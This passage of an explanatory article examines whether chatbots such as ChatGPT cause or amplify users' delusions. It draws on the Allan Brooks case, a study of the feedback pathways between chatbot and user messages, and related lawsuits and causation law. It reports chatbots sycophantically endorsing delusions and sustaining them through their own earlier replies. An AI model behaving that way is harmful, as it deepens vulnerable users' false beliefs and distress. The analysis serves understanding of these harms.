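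Population-wide figures don't show which of the two accounts is correct. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 490,000 people based on the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues cite. But Brosnahan and Lipińska point out that the data don't show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot use.

Brooks's story does not fit the rival account well. He had no known history of mental illness, and his belief collapsed within hours of a clear contradiction, whereas a delusion in the strict psychiatric sense stays fixed. He was smoking cannabis heavily by the end, but that began after he had come to believe the theory. He was also sleeping badly and under strain, however, and no one can know how that May would have gone with a blunter assistant.

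Brosnahan and Lipińska take a third view, that a chatbot is a "structurally permissive environment" in which existing vulnerabilities grow, rather than a cause of psychosis. The difference between this view and mutual amplification is partly a matter of wording. If a person would have stayed well without the chatbot, then the chatbot was one of the causes, even if the person's vulnerability was another.

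### Four pathways and how fast they fade

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate these influences in real conversations. They studied 390,447 messages exchanged between 19 participants and chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3 percent of their messages, and chatbots in 28.6 percent of theirs.

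The researchers then estimated how each delusional message changed the chance of later ones, through four pathways. A user's message can affect the chatbot (mirroring) or the same user's later messages (entrenchment). A chatbot's message can affect the user (reinforcement) or the chatbot's own later messages (self-consistency). For users, the model is

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β_CH × *z*_CH + β_HH × *z*_HH

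where C stands for the chatbot and H for the human. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline is α, each β is the strength of a pathway, and each *z* is the influence that has built up along it. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. The influence builds up and fades according to

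*z*_t = e^(−λ) × (*z*_(t−1) + *u*_t)

where *u*_t counts the delusional messages that have just arrived and λ is the rate of decay. If such messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence accumulates.

The first two columns of numbers below are the researchers' estimates. The last two come from putting those estimates into the equations for a single delusional message.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next message (log-odds) | Total effect on all later messages |
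|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

A turn here means one message from whoever is being influenced. The equation applies one round of decay before the influence reaches the next message, which reduces the strength from 5.68 to 1.25. For a typical participant, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional from about 7 to 21 percent. One from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5 to 8 percent.

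The chatbot's influence on the user starts out weaker but fades more slowly:

| Turns after the message | User to chatbot | Chatbot to user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The two influences are equal when 5.68e^(−1.51*n*) = 1.25e^(−0.86*n*), which gives *n* = ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have a strong, brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting effect on people. They are right, but both effects have nearly disappeared by the time the chatbot's is larger. Summed over all later turns, a user's delusional message still affects the chatbot more (1.6) than a chatbot's delusional message affects the user (0.9).

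Even so, the accumulated influence in these conversations was higher on average from chatbot to user (0.38) than from user to chatbot (0.24), although the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. This is probably because the chatbots sent about 60,000 delusional messages and the users about 28,000, so the small influence of each message reached users much more often.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, averaging 1.09. These estimates imply that if a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every one of a long run of messages, there is about an 80 percent chance that its next message will too, even if the user has stopped saying anything delusional. In Brooks's transcript, for example, when he asked on 13 May whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, it reminded him of the encryption keys he had "cracked", an achievement that existed only in its earlier messages.

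This result suggests that sycophancy, which most public discussion blames, is only part of the problem. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still keep supporting a delusion because of what it had already written. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. The result also supports Adler's suggestion, reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), that products should gently nudge people to end long sessions and start new ones. A new chat removes the earlier messages, though stored memory might bring some of them back.

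All four pathways operate through the conversation so far and require no change to the model's weights. Brooks's three weeks could have unfolded as they did without anything he typed being used for training. Retraining can, however, make the next version of a model more or less inclined to mirror its users or to stand by its own mistakes.

### Does the model rule out the rival account?

Mehta and colleagues compared their model with a one-way version in which the chatbot can echo the user, but users' messages depend only on their own earlier ones. The full model fitted much better. Twice the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was 2,988. The full model has three extra parameters (the average strength of the chatbot's influence on the user, its variation between people and its decay rate), so chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only one time in twenty.

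The figure of 2,988 measures how sure we can be that the pattern exists, not how strong it is, and it is large partly because there is so much data. Averaged over about 181,000 user messages, the full model gave what the user actually wrote a probability less than 1 percent higher than the one-way model did. The influence could still matter, since most user messages were not delusional and both models could predict them easily.

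Rejecting the one-way model also doesn't rule out that the delusion would have happened anyway. This test relies on time order, so it can't exclude a hidden cause, such as a developing mania that shows up in both sides' messages.

The labels add another difficulty. The language model judged each message together with the three before it, so one plainly delusional message might have affected the labels of the next three, which would look like one speaker influencing the other. Human raters agreed only moderately about what counted as delusional. Their agreement was 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for users' messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most raters would not have flagged about a third of the user messages that the language model flagged.

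Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group. People whose chatbots had talked them out of a delusion would have little reason to join, so they are probably underrepresented. Brooks now works for the group, which means his case and these statistics are not fully independent evidence.

The study also can't show what a better reply would have achieved. It treats a firm correction the same as an unrelated remark, because neither endorses a delusion. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. Contradiction worked for Brooks, but he had asked for it, and it came from a chatbot that had not spent three weeks agreeing with him.

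The study is therefore good evidence that delusional statements by users follow those by chatbots and vice versa, but only moderate evidence that the chatbots made people worse. It gives some support to mutual amplification, which predicts this pattern of influence.

### How the lawsuits assign the cause

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. His lawyers attribute the outcome almost entirely to the product. They say that he had no earlier illness and that the outcome was a predictable result of OpenAI's decisions to cut short its safety testing and to design ChatGPT to be sycophantic, remember personal details and keep people talking. Adler, by contrast, told Nolan that such cases probably come from a mix of product design, the underlying model's tendencies, the way some people interact with AI, and the support that companies provide.

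That last item matters for negligence, which depends partly on what a company knew or should have known. When Brooks reported psychological harm to OpenAI, the company sent an early reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. Milton also quotes a later message in which a support worker described a "critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI had already developed the classifiers that flagged most of ChatGPT's replies when Adler used them. This evidence makes it harder to argue that nobody could have noticed, though it doesn't prove that the replies caused the delusion.

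OpenAI has mostly avoided the question of cause in its public statements. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to distress, and it told Milton that the situation was heartbreaking. It has been more direct in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, brought seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT and said that Raine's risk factors predated his use of it. This is a legal form of the argument that the outcome would have happened anyway.

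Other plaintiffs describe the link in different ways. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the family alleges that ChatGPT caused both a young man's mental illness and his death after the upgrade to GPT-4o. George Mason University summarises the core allegation in the Garcia case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, as being that personalised content "contributed to" a 14-year-old's decision to end his life. Contribution is easier to prove than sole causation, and it better describes the effect a feedback loop would have.

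In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued an important early ruling in the Garcia case, letting most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

It is still unclear whether other courts will treat chatbots as products. Strict product liability makes a company responsible for a defect even if the company was careful, but courts have usually regarded software as a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. According to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, Brooks has brought claims under strict product liability,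 negligence and California's unfair competition law.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped his suit with several others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one court could manage them. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Sole, substantial or shared causation

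In California, a defendant can be liable without being the only cause of the harm. Juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it. If the plaintiff was also careless, the jury can reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, even under strict product liability.

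The substantial-factor test suits a feedback loop fairly well, because several people's conduct can be a substantial factor in the same harm and the jury need not decide who started it. OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that Brooks asked leading questions, that his friends encouraged him or that he kept going back.

The test still depends on a comparison with something that didn't happen. In a claim about defective design, the comparison is with Brooks using a safer version of ChatGPT, rather than with a world without ChatGPT. His lawyers can point to the evening when blunt answers from Gemini ended the delusion. OpenAI could reply that Gemini had failed to challenge him the week before, and that by 24 May he was ready to hear bad news.

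Statistics on how often users become delusional could help civil courts, which ask whether causation is more likely than not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 10,000 heavy users would become delusional with a blunt assistant and 5 in 10,000 with a sycophantic one, and that the sycophantic one protects nobody from delusion. Three of every five people who became delusional with the sycophantic assistant would then have stayed well with the blunt one, so in the absence of other evidence, causation would be more likely than not for each of them. If the blunt assistant's rate were 3 in 10,000, only two in five would have stayed well, and the same plaintiff would not meet the standard. Nobody has measured these rates, and they can't be estimated from the model by Mehta and colleagues, because all its participants had become delusional.

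A plaintiff who was already ill can still win, but has to prove that the chatbot made the illness worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had. In California, he could recover damages for the worsening but not for the illness itself, so a jury would have to estimate how ill he would have become if the chatbot had answered differently.
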